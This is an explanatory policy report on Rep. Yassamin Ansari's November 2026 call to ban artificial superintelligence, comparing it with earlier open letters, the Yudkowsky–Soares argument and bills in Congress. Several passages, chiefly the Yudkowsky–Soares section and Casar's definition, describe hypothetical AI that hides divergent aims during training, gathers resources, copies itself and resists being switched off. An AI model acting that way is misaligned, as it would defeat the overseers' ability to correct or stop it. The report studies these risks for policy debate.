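# Rep. Yassamin Ansari's call to ban artificial superintelligence: its precedents, the definition problem and the bill in Congress

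## What Ansari asked for and what the words mean

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that would exceed human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, politicians and employees of AI companies want governments to ban building it because they doubt people could control it. In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. On 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, Rep. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote on X that a ban should be among the first things her party takes up in the new Congress.

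### The post and the election

Ansari wrote in her post that three things need to be "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". She wants a ban on artificial superintelligence, a "pause on advanced AI development" and "regulation of this out of control industry". The post is a single sentence as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, published the next day.

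"Day 1" refers to the election result. On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate, so from January they will chair the committees and control what comes to a vote. Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, is still president and can sign or veto bills.

AI played some part in the campaign, but the result is hard to read as a verdict on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware reported that data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, were an issue on many ballots and that most Americans voted against them. It attributed much of that opposition to electricity bills, noise and other local effects. In Ansari's state of Arizona, the backlash against data centers helped Democrats to historic victories, according to Priest (2026), in *Data center regulation could be first test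 of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta* (a trifecta is control of the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature). An NBC News exit poll that circulated on X found AI and data centers to be a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, but because the question combined the two, it doesn't show how many of those voters were worried about superintelligence rather than their power bills.

### Her earlier record on AI

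Ansari represents Arizona's third congressional district. Her earlier work on AI addressed how people use existing systems. In the summer of 2025 she introduced the AI Impersonation Prevention Act, after an impostor used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact senior security officials. The bill would forbid using AI-generated content to impersonate a federal official, from the president down to members of Congress, with intent to mislead. It would exempt parody, satire and expressive content that carries a clear disclaimer. Five other Democrats cosponsored it. In *Rep. Ansari Introduces AI Impersonation Prevention Act to Safeguard National Security* (2025), a press release from her office, she called for "stringent guardrails and accountability" because AI would become more powerful and accessible.

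In April 2026, Ansari took part in a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account published by Rep. Dave Min's office, she raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, the technology's energy use and its effects on the climate. Others brought up catastrophe, including Eli Crane, a Republican who also represents Arizona, who asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

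Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June 2026 to halt the construction of data centers. At the end of August, the sponsor list in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) had 15 Democrats, including Adelita Grijalva of Arizona but not Ansari. None of this conflicts with the November post, but impersonation, military use and energy are very different issues from superintelligence, and the post looks more like a new position than a restatement of an old one.

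### Whether the post endorses the Sanders–Casar bill

Within a day, other people had linked Ansari's post to the Sanders–Casar bill. On 5 November the X account Coin Bureau quoted her and added that Sanders and Casar had already introduced a bill that "would do exactly that". *Democrats are pushing to put America's AI industry under federal control* (Mark, 2026), a post on a markets blog, reprinted this. Its headline attributed the effort to Democrats as a whole and included prison terms for violators. The prison terms come from the bill. Ansari did not mention a penalty, and her sentence does not name a bill.

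So the pairing is Coin Bureau's, and there is no record of Ansari linking to the bill herself. I also found no documentation that she cosponsored it. Forkast, a trade site, wrote in early September that the bill had no cosponsors, but Sanders and Casar had not yet published a text. When they did so on 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) named only the two of them. Neither article can show whether Ansari signed on later, but Congress's public list of the bill's cosponsors would.

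The wording does connect Ansari's call to the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, sets out a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Those are Ansari's three demands. The phrase "pause on advanced AI development" also matches almost word for word what Sanders posted on X on 3 September, when he announced the bill. On the day progressives in Congress unveiled the ban, Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they were already describing it as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. Ansari very probably had the bill in mind, or at least the campaign around it. But that is an inference from similar language, and it does not commit her to the bill's definitions, penalties or new department.

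### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI more capable than AGI. Roll Call explained both terms in September and called them theoretical.

The industry is less sure that AGI is still theoretical. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). There is no agreed test of whether he is right, so a ban on systems just above AGI may turn out to cover systems close to products that companies already sell.

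The people who want to ban superintelligence don't always mean the same thing by it. Wu describes it as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Sanders's office includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the word "match" would extend the ban to AGI. In remarks that the clip service Grabien transcribed in *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". His description depends on whether people can control the system, while the others depend on how capable it is. It would cover a system of middling intelligence that copied itself across the internet and resisted shutdown, but not a brilliant system with a working off switch. Trump has said that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and under that usage a ban on superintelligence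 would apply to all AI.

The post's other technical phrase, "advanced AI", has no fixed meaning either. People who use it mostly mean frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, so the models it covers change as AI improves. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's best model and is now far behind the leading ones. A law with a threshold set at the 2023 frontier would by now cover a great many ordinary products, and a law that referred to "the frontier" would cover a different set of models every few months. Many of those who want a ban fear that a frontier model could quickly lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI that then does the same.

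### Three demands that can stand alone

A prohibition forbids anyone to build a certain kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Under a pause, developers stop work on advanced systems for a time and may then resume. Regulation allows the work to continue, subject to duties such as testing, reporting incidents or getting a licence. Ansari asked for all three together, but Congress could pass any one without the others.

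The clearest stand-alone version of the prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in October 2025. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes the statement's central request for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. A statute on that model would not affect any AI system now on the market or create an agency, and it would halt a current training run only if the result was going to be superintelligent.

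The same moratorium bill is an example of a pause with neither a ban nor a rulebook, as is its House version, which Ansari had not sponsored by August. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a temporary prohibition on building or expanding data centers until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI. This is an indirect pause. Companies could still train new models in the data centers they already have, so the bill would not by itself deliver the pause on development that Ansari wants.

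Regulation by itself is the most common of the three, and the word covers measures of very different strength. The AI Kill Switch Act of Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, which Common Dreams noted would be voluntary. A member of Congress could vote for either bill and claim, with some justification, to have delivered on "regulation of this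 out of control industry".

The ban, the pause and regulation also do different things, so their order and combination matter. If Congress passed only the ban, companies could keep training stronger models up to a threshold that nobody knows how to locate in advance. If it passed only the pause, work would resume when the pause ended, and superintelligence would still be a legal goal. Regulation without a ban implies that a company could one day get permission to build superintelligence if it met the conditions.

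Sanders and Casar deal with this by linking the measures. The pause lasts until a new department has issued safety rules, those rules then govern advanced AI, and the ban on superintelligence stays in force throughout. Casar has stressed that this would not pause all AI systems. Ansari's sentence does not link the measures this way. It is compatible with their plan, but also with three separate bills that pass in different years or not at all.

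Supporting one measure does not mean supporting another, either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

### What a drafter would still have to decide

The first gap is that the post doesn't define which systems the rules would cover. It applies the pause to advanced AI and the ban to superintelligence, but gives no way to tell whether a particular model is either. A company needs to know before it starts a training run whether the rules will cover the resulting model, and a prosecutor would have to prove afterwards that they did.

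"A ban on artificial superintelligence" could forbid training such a system, releasing it, using it inside the company that made it, or publishing research that would help someone else build it. A law against release alone would let a company build a superintelligent system and keep it for its own use. The danger Sanders describes, a machine that acts independently of human control, does not depend on whether the public can buy access. The sponsors' summary covers both developing and deploying. The post specifies "development" for the pause but does not say which acts the ban would cover.

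The proposals differ in how long a pause or ban would last. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. The data center bills would end their pauses once Congress has legislated, and Sanders and Casar would end theirs once a regulator has written its rules, which could take years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban, while the 2025 Statement would allow a ban to end once its conditions are met. Ansari's wording is compatible with either a permanent or a conditional ban.

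The bills just described also differ on who would enforce the rules. They give the job to a new cabinet department, to Homeland Security or, where the guidelines are voluntary, to nobody. Drafters also have to choose the penalties. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A law that only fined companies would be far milder but could meet the same one-line demand.

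Ansari does not mention other countries in her post. An act of Congress can bind American companies but cannot stop a laboratory in China from training a model. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause for this reason, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for something narrower, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump describes the matter as a race that the United States is winning. A drafter would have to choose whether the American ban takes effect immediately or only once other countries have agreed to the same.

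## Public statements that called for a prohibition before her

Scientists and campaigners had been asking for versions of Ansari's three measures since March 2023. The first well-known letter called for six months of restraint from AI companies. By the end of 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed a call for a prohibition with no end date.

### A six-month pause and a sentence on extinction

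On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains the Sanders data center bill, quotes the letter as saying that the pause should be "public and verifiable" and that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if it could not start quickly.

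No leading lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched a rival AI company, xAI, that summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he declined to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now calls that a mistake, because opponents have spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warns about future systems, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023. In Congress, Sanders's data center bill cites the letter in support of a halt to construction, although the passage it quotes is about training runs.

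In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice worries about the most severe risks. More than 350 researchers and executives signed the statement at its launch, and others signed later.

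The sentence does not call for a law, a pause or a ban, which helps explain who was willing to sign. Mowshowitz lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, all of whom were running companies that build the systems in question. Their signatures are evidence that they took the danger seriously, but not that they wanted a ban.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody should build it

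Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted a prohibition. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI models. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing the model line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the model will pursue in new circumstances. Training may therefore instil aims that produce good behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence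 with aims of its own would have reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, and by definition it would be better than people at achieving its aims. Engineers usually fix faults by trial and error, but they couldn't do that here because the failure would kill everyone.

If that is right, it makes no difference which company or country builds the system, and a ban in one country is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which governments would put advanced AI chips in monitored facilities, outlaw research that makes AI training more efficient, and be ready to use force to uphold both rules. They suggest a very low threshold for monitoring, about eight of the best chips of 2024.

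Critics mostly attack the step from imperfect training to lethal aims. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate transcribed by Shapira, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, said he had not seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would come about "mechanically". He expects developers and governments to learn from smaller failures along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in a model too weak to escape human control reveals little about a model strong enough to escape. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If those lessons apply, a drafter can write rules that tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. Otherwise, gathering that evidence is itself dangerous, which makes the case for an outright ban much stronger.

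### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three research groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and some employees of AI companies, and the total later passed 300.

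They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is prohibited whatever its benefits. The organisers' examples included AI command of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot shut down. They left negotiators to decide the list. They did not propose a ban on superintelligence itself, although a strict requirement that people be able to shut AI down would rule out many of the systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

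The deadline falls eight weeks after Ansari's post. A year after the call, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). That principle is still some way from an enforceable list. A week later, Brakel (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for an international institution to govern AI in *We must pressure AI companies*, but such an institution would still have to be created.

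### The 2025 Statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute published its second major text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement is one sentence under a short paragraph of context. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and until it has "strong public buy-in". It specifies no threshold, agency, penalty or date.

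The signatories got most of the attention. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release in a copy dated several months after the launch, lists among the first names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and five Nobel laureates. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leader Walter Kim; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Mowshowitz also quotes Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who signed. The Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the extinction sentence, are not among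 the names in the release.

Published counts of the Statement's signatures differ. The institute reported more than 15,000 on the day of the launch, Mowshowitz saw 32,214 soon afterwards, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter put the total above 50,000. The Statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but a list of open letters kept by the Future of Life Institute appears to give 134,015. One page may be out of date, or the larger number may include more partner petitions. Both figures are well above the 2023 letter's total, but it would be best to ask the institute which is right before citing one in a hearing.

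Signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, who also signed, reads it as a rule against any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. Russell's version could become law through a licensing agency, while Mowshowitz's would need a criminal or civil prohibition that applies before anyone knows for certain what a training run will produce.

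### What the two conditions would require

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not merely that it *can* be. Even if a laboratory published a sound method for controlling such a system, the condition would not be met, because its competitors might ignore the method. Read strictly, the condition requires a consensus about how developers will actually behave, and probably about how well they will be supervised.

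Supporters also have not settled how much risk is acceptable. In the press release, Bengio says that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to a demand for zero risk. Mowshowitz wants a very low risk but doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. In his debate with Ball, Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, cited nuclear regulation as an example of how a law can set a number. It requires a company to calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. The limit for superintelligence would need to be lower, because a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. Many people accept that risk of a reactor meltdown, but few would accept the same risk of human extinction.

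Somebody then has to declare that the consensus exists. A survey of AI researchers would be the most literal test, but its result would depend on who counted as a scientist, and many of the best-informed people work for the companies that want permission. A standing panel could weigh the evidence, such as the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". Congress could name that panel, or an American equivalent such as the National Academies of Sciences, as the body whose report counts. A regulator with its own experts could also decide, as in drug approval. This option would be the easiest for a court to review, but an agency's decision would not be a consensus in any ordinary sense.

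Public buy-in could mean the approval of one country or of the whole world. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory, argues that without global consensus everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. On that view, American approval would not be enough, and no institution could record the world's approval. Within one country, a drafter could measure public buy-in by polls, a referendum or a vote of the legislature. The institute released a national poll with the Statement, so it evidently regards polling as evidence of what the public wants. But poll answers change with the wording of the question and recent news. The United States has no national referendum, so a vote in Congress is the only practical test in American law.

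One reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI "more or less forever". The objection has some merit. Nobody polled the public before the printing press or the car, and the scientists who understood a technology best often argued about its safety for decades after people adopted it. A signatory can answer that none of those inventions could have ended the human race on its first failure, but this will persuade only people who already accept that superintelligence might.

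### The complaint that the Statement names no mechanism

Ball made the main criticism within days of publication. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the Statement counterproductive and argued that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign". The signatories had endorsed an aim, but to achieve it governments would need a global body powerful enough to stop everyone else, which Ball considers a serious danger in itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

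In the debate with Tegmark a few weeks later, Ball said that the first condition undermines itself. He argued that researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculation, and must build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. Because the ban forbids building it, a specially authorised group would have to do the work. That group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments. Ball therefore objects to the words that make the ban conditional. In the earlier written exchange that Mowshowitz reports, Ball had said that he "would have remained silent" if the text had simply rejected superintelligence for ever.

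The organisers and their allies responded to the charge of vagueness partly by defending it. The writer Scott Alexander argued that a statement of values can show people how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can follow. Tegmark compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could rightly call for a ban before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, since an inspector can count the children in a factory, but there is no agreed way to recognise a superintelligence, especially before one exists.

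In the debate, Tegmark also argued that a good law would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts with no financial stake that a system would not cause harms such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. A company that could not show control over its system would not get approval. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires manufacturers to measure all of a drug's side effects and then weighs them against the benefits, rather than keeping a list of banned side effects.

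Ball noted that this was now a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not dispute it. Ball then objected on practical grounds that aviation regulators check whether turbines and other parts meet known standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, and that general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use such a regulator to block harmless products, for example by having it reject models that put people out of work. He conceded that liability law works poorly for very large and unlikely harms, which are a classic case for public policy. So the two men disagreed less about whether rules are needed than about whether to write them before having the experience that would normally shape them.

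Tegmark's mechanism addresses part of the complaint by identifying who would certify safety and giving companies a reason to invest in it. But it replaces "broad scientific consensus" with the judgement of an agency's experts, and it drops public buy-in unless the vote to create the agency counts. It also doesn't resolve Ball's problem about research, because a company would still have to build a system before testing it. Tegmark's approach would presumably allow that in stages, with approval needed at each one.

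The loudest opponents of the Statement said that superintelligence would not arrive within the next few years. Mowshowitz replied that, if so, a ban would hardly affect anyone in the meantime. This was a good reply in October 2025, but it is weaker now that OpenAI's president has described a model already on sale as possibly AGI, because a ban would affect real training plans much sooner.

### Statements and events of 2026

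The institute then made the prohibition part of a larger programme. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March, calls for a ban on superintelligence under almost the same two conditions as the 2025 Statement, and adds a ban on systems that improve themselves autonomously. The superintelligence ban is a small part of the document, which NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described as a set of 33 principles. About 40 organisations are listed as endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The Alliance for Secure AI is also listed, but its head did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, so endorsing a conditional prohibition as one item among many evidently does not commit a group to supporting a permanent one in a bill.

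On 15 September the institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. The programme previewed in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) included Sanders, Casar, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, an archbishop and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears. The event consisted of speeches, with no new text to sign, so attendance can't be treated as support for a ban. Sanders called on Trump to use his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted the president to act alone. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips, which would probably make Sanders's treaty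 harder to negotiate.

Eight days later Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, had already reported on efforts in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence by statute. The institute's requests had meanwhile become more concrete. Aguirre, who is now its president, used the UN meetings that month to ask every country to require companies to get a licence before developing a system and another before releasing it, to impose liability that includes criminal liability for executives, to halt the most dangerous capabilities, and to bar companies that don't comply from the market. He singled out recursive self-improvement as one of those capabilities. Brakel, the institute's policy director, asked governments to press companies to limit it until researchers had made it safe.

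These lists are the fullest reply so far to the complaint that the 2025 Statement had no mechanism. They also shift the target from superintelligence, a property of a system that doesn't exist yet, to recursive self-improvement, which a company does with staff and computers that an inspector could look at. Two weeks after Ansari's post, the Future of Life Institute turned from governments to a single company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

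### Where Ansari's sentence fits

The table compares the main texts on the four points a drafter has to settle. It omits the Pro-Human AI Declaration because the declaration's clause on superintelligence nearly repeats the 2025 Statement.

| Text | Pause or prohibition | How it ends | What it covers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Pause | After at least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments |
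| Extinction-risk sentence | Neither | Does not apply | No specific systems | Nobody named |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prohibition | When understanding is far better; no formal test | Superintelligence and the research and chips that lead to it | Governments, by treaty |
| Red-lines call | Prohibition of particular uses and behaviours | No end stated | A list for negotiators to agree | Governments, by the end of 2026 |
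| 2025 Statement | Prohibition | When both conditions hold | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named |
| Sanders at the Assembly | Both | Not stated | Advanced AI and superintelligence | The United States and China, by treaty |
| Ansari's post | Both | Not stated | Advanced AI and superintelligence | Congressional Democrats |

Ansari's sentence is closest to what Sanders asked for at the Assembly, but it doesn't call for a treaty. Like the 2023 letter, it calls for a pause, but it sets no minimum length, refers to "advanced AI" without a fixed reference point such as GPT-4, and doesn't require that outsiders be able to verify the pause. Those details in the letter made it unusually easy for anyone to tell on a given day whether a company was complying, at least if the company was honest about its training runs.

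Ansari's post calls for a ban on the same thing as the 2025 Statement but leaves out both of the Statement's conditions, which may be only because a post on X is short. Yudkowsky and Soares also want an unconditional ban, though they would say that an American law alone cannot prevent what they fear. The red-lines call has the least in common with her post, since its signatories wanted governments to agree on specific forbidden uses and behaviours, and she mentions none. The extinction sentence gives a reason for acting but proposes no measures, while her post proposes three and gives no reason beyond describing the industry as "out of control".

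Ansari is the most specific about who should act. The 2025 Statement did not say who should impose the prohibition, and the 2023 letter called first on the companies. Ansari called on her party in Congress to act and said when to start.

### A permanent or a conditional ban

Sanders and Casar chose a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than the conditional one in the 2025 Statement, which Sanders's earlier bill had quoted. The legal difference is smaller than it sounds, because no Congress can bind a later one and a "permanent" ban lasts only until Congress repeals it. The drafter's choice determines who can end the ban. Repealing a permanent ban would take majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A panel or an agency could lift a conditional ban by finding that the conditions hold, and opponents would then have to go to court or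 pass a new law to stop the work.

The best argument for a conditional ban is that the conditions match the reason for banning superintelligence. Most signatories object to it because nobody knows how to control it, and much of that objection would go away if somebody learned how. Bengio speaks of advancing safely toward superintelligence, which suggests that he doesn't want to ban it permanently. Conditions may also encourage safety work. Tegmark estimated that the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials and safety. He attributes the gap to incentives, because the first drug company to meet the standard makes a great deal of money. A permanent ban would give AI companies no such incentive.

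But the same prize gives companies a reason to manufacture consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, recalls colleagues saying that they needed "to sell the public on AGI" so that people would not stop them from building it. If the law included a test of public buy-in, companies would make this persuasion part of their business plans. A test of scientific consensus would make the opinions of a few hundred researchers very valuable to their employers. Companies would have less to lobby for under a permanent ban, because only Congress could change it. Such a ban would also avoid Ball's problem of the authorised monopoly, provided it made no exception for government laboratories.

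Kokotajlo supposed that the Statement included the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. The conditions did not persuade Ball, but they may have helped persuade others. Russell's defence of the text depends on them, and a signatory such as Bengio might have hesitated to sign without them.

A drafter could also combine the two. The statute would prohibit superintelligence with no end date, require a scientific panel to report regularly on whether anyone can build it safely, and let Congress lift the ban only by a vote after a favourable report. The panel would certify the science, and members of Congress would have to answer to voters for claiming that the public had agreed. This would preserve most of what the 2025 signatories asked for, but it would leave the final decision to Congress, which might vote under pressure from the industry or out of fear that China was about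 to build superintelligence first.

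## Earlier bills and calls by elected officials

Two US senators introduced a bill on superintelligence in September 2025, three weeks before the 2025 Statement came out. They proposed testing and planning for it, but not banning it. Over the next year, other members of Congress tried to fund research, set voluntary standards and halt data center construction. A member of the British Parliament called for an outright ban nine months before Sanders and Casar did.

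### Compulsory testing

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

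Under the ban on release, a company that took part in the testing and handed over the materials could release its model even if the model did badly. The department would send the company a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. The ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally as long as it submitted the model for testing.

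The programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the department to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose options for "preventing or managing" it, including "potential nationalization". These would only be proposals, and the government would presumably need another law before it could take over a company. Nationalisation would also transfer the work to the government rather than end it, which is close to the authorised monopoly that Ball warned about.

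Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors wanted Congress to base permanent rules on test results, much as Ball later argued that rules should follow experience. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears would object that a company has to build a dangerous system before anyone can test it, and that the bill would not stop any training runs.

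MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* describes an earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, that would have created a federal office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment. Hawley and Blumenthal added the fines and the planning for superintelligence, but their bill has made little progress so far. In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican as the only cosponsors, and showed no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

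### Halting construction

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, would bar companies from starting or continuing to build or upgrade AI data centers. Without the ban on upgrades, companies could fill their existing buildings with newer chips. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with either liquid cooling or very high power per server rack, even if no one uses it for AI. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting could therefore count.

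To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that provide a set of guarantees, and one of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and prevent AI from displacing them. They would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that the communities affected can reject the centers.

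That last requirement leaves the final decision to Congress. The bill does not appoint anyone to judge whether the guarantees are good enough, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without providing any of them. The list is better understood as Sanders's terms for a deal, and those terms do not include a ban on superintelligence. Congress could meet all of them and still let a company develop a superintelligent system, as long as the company did not release it without approval.

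The bill's findings, which give reasons for it but impose no duties, show that superintelligence was only one of several motives. Six of the ten warnings in the first list concern jobs, and one is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. The second list, which ends with the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement, includes remarks from the heads of leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

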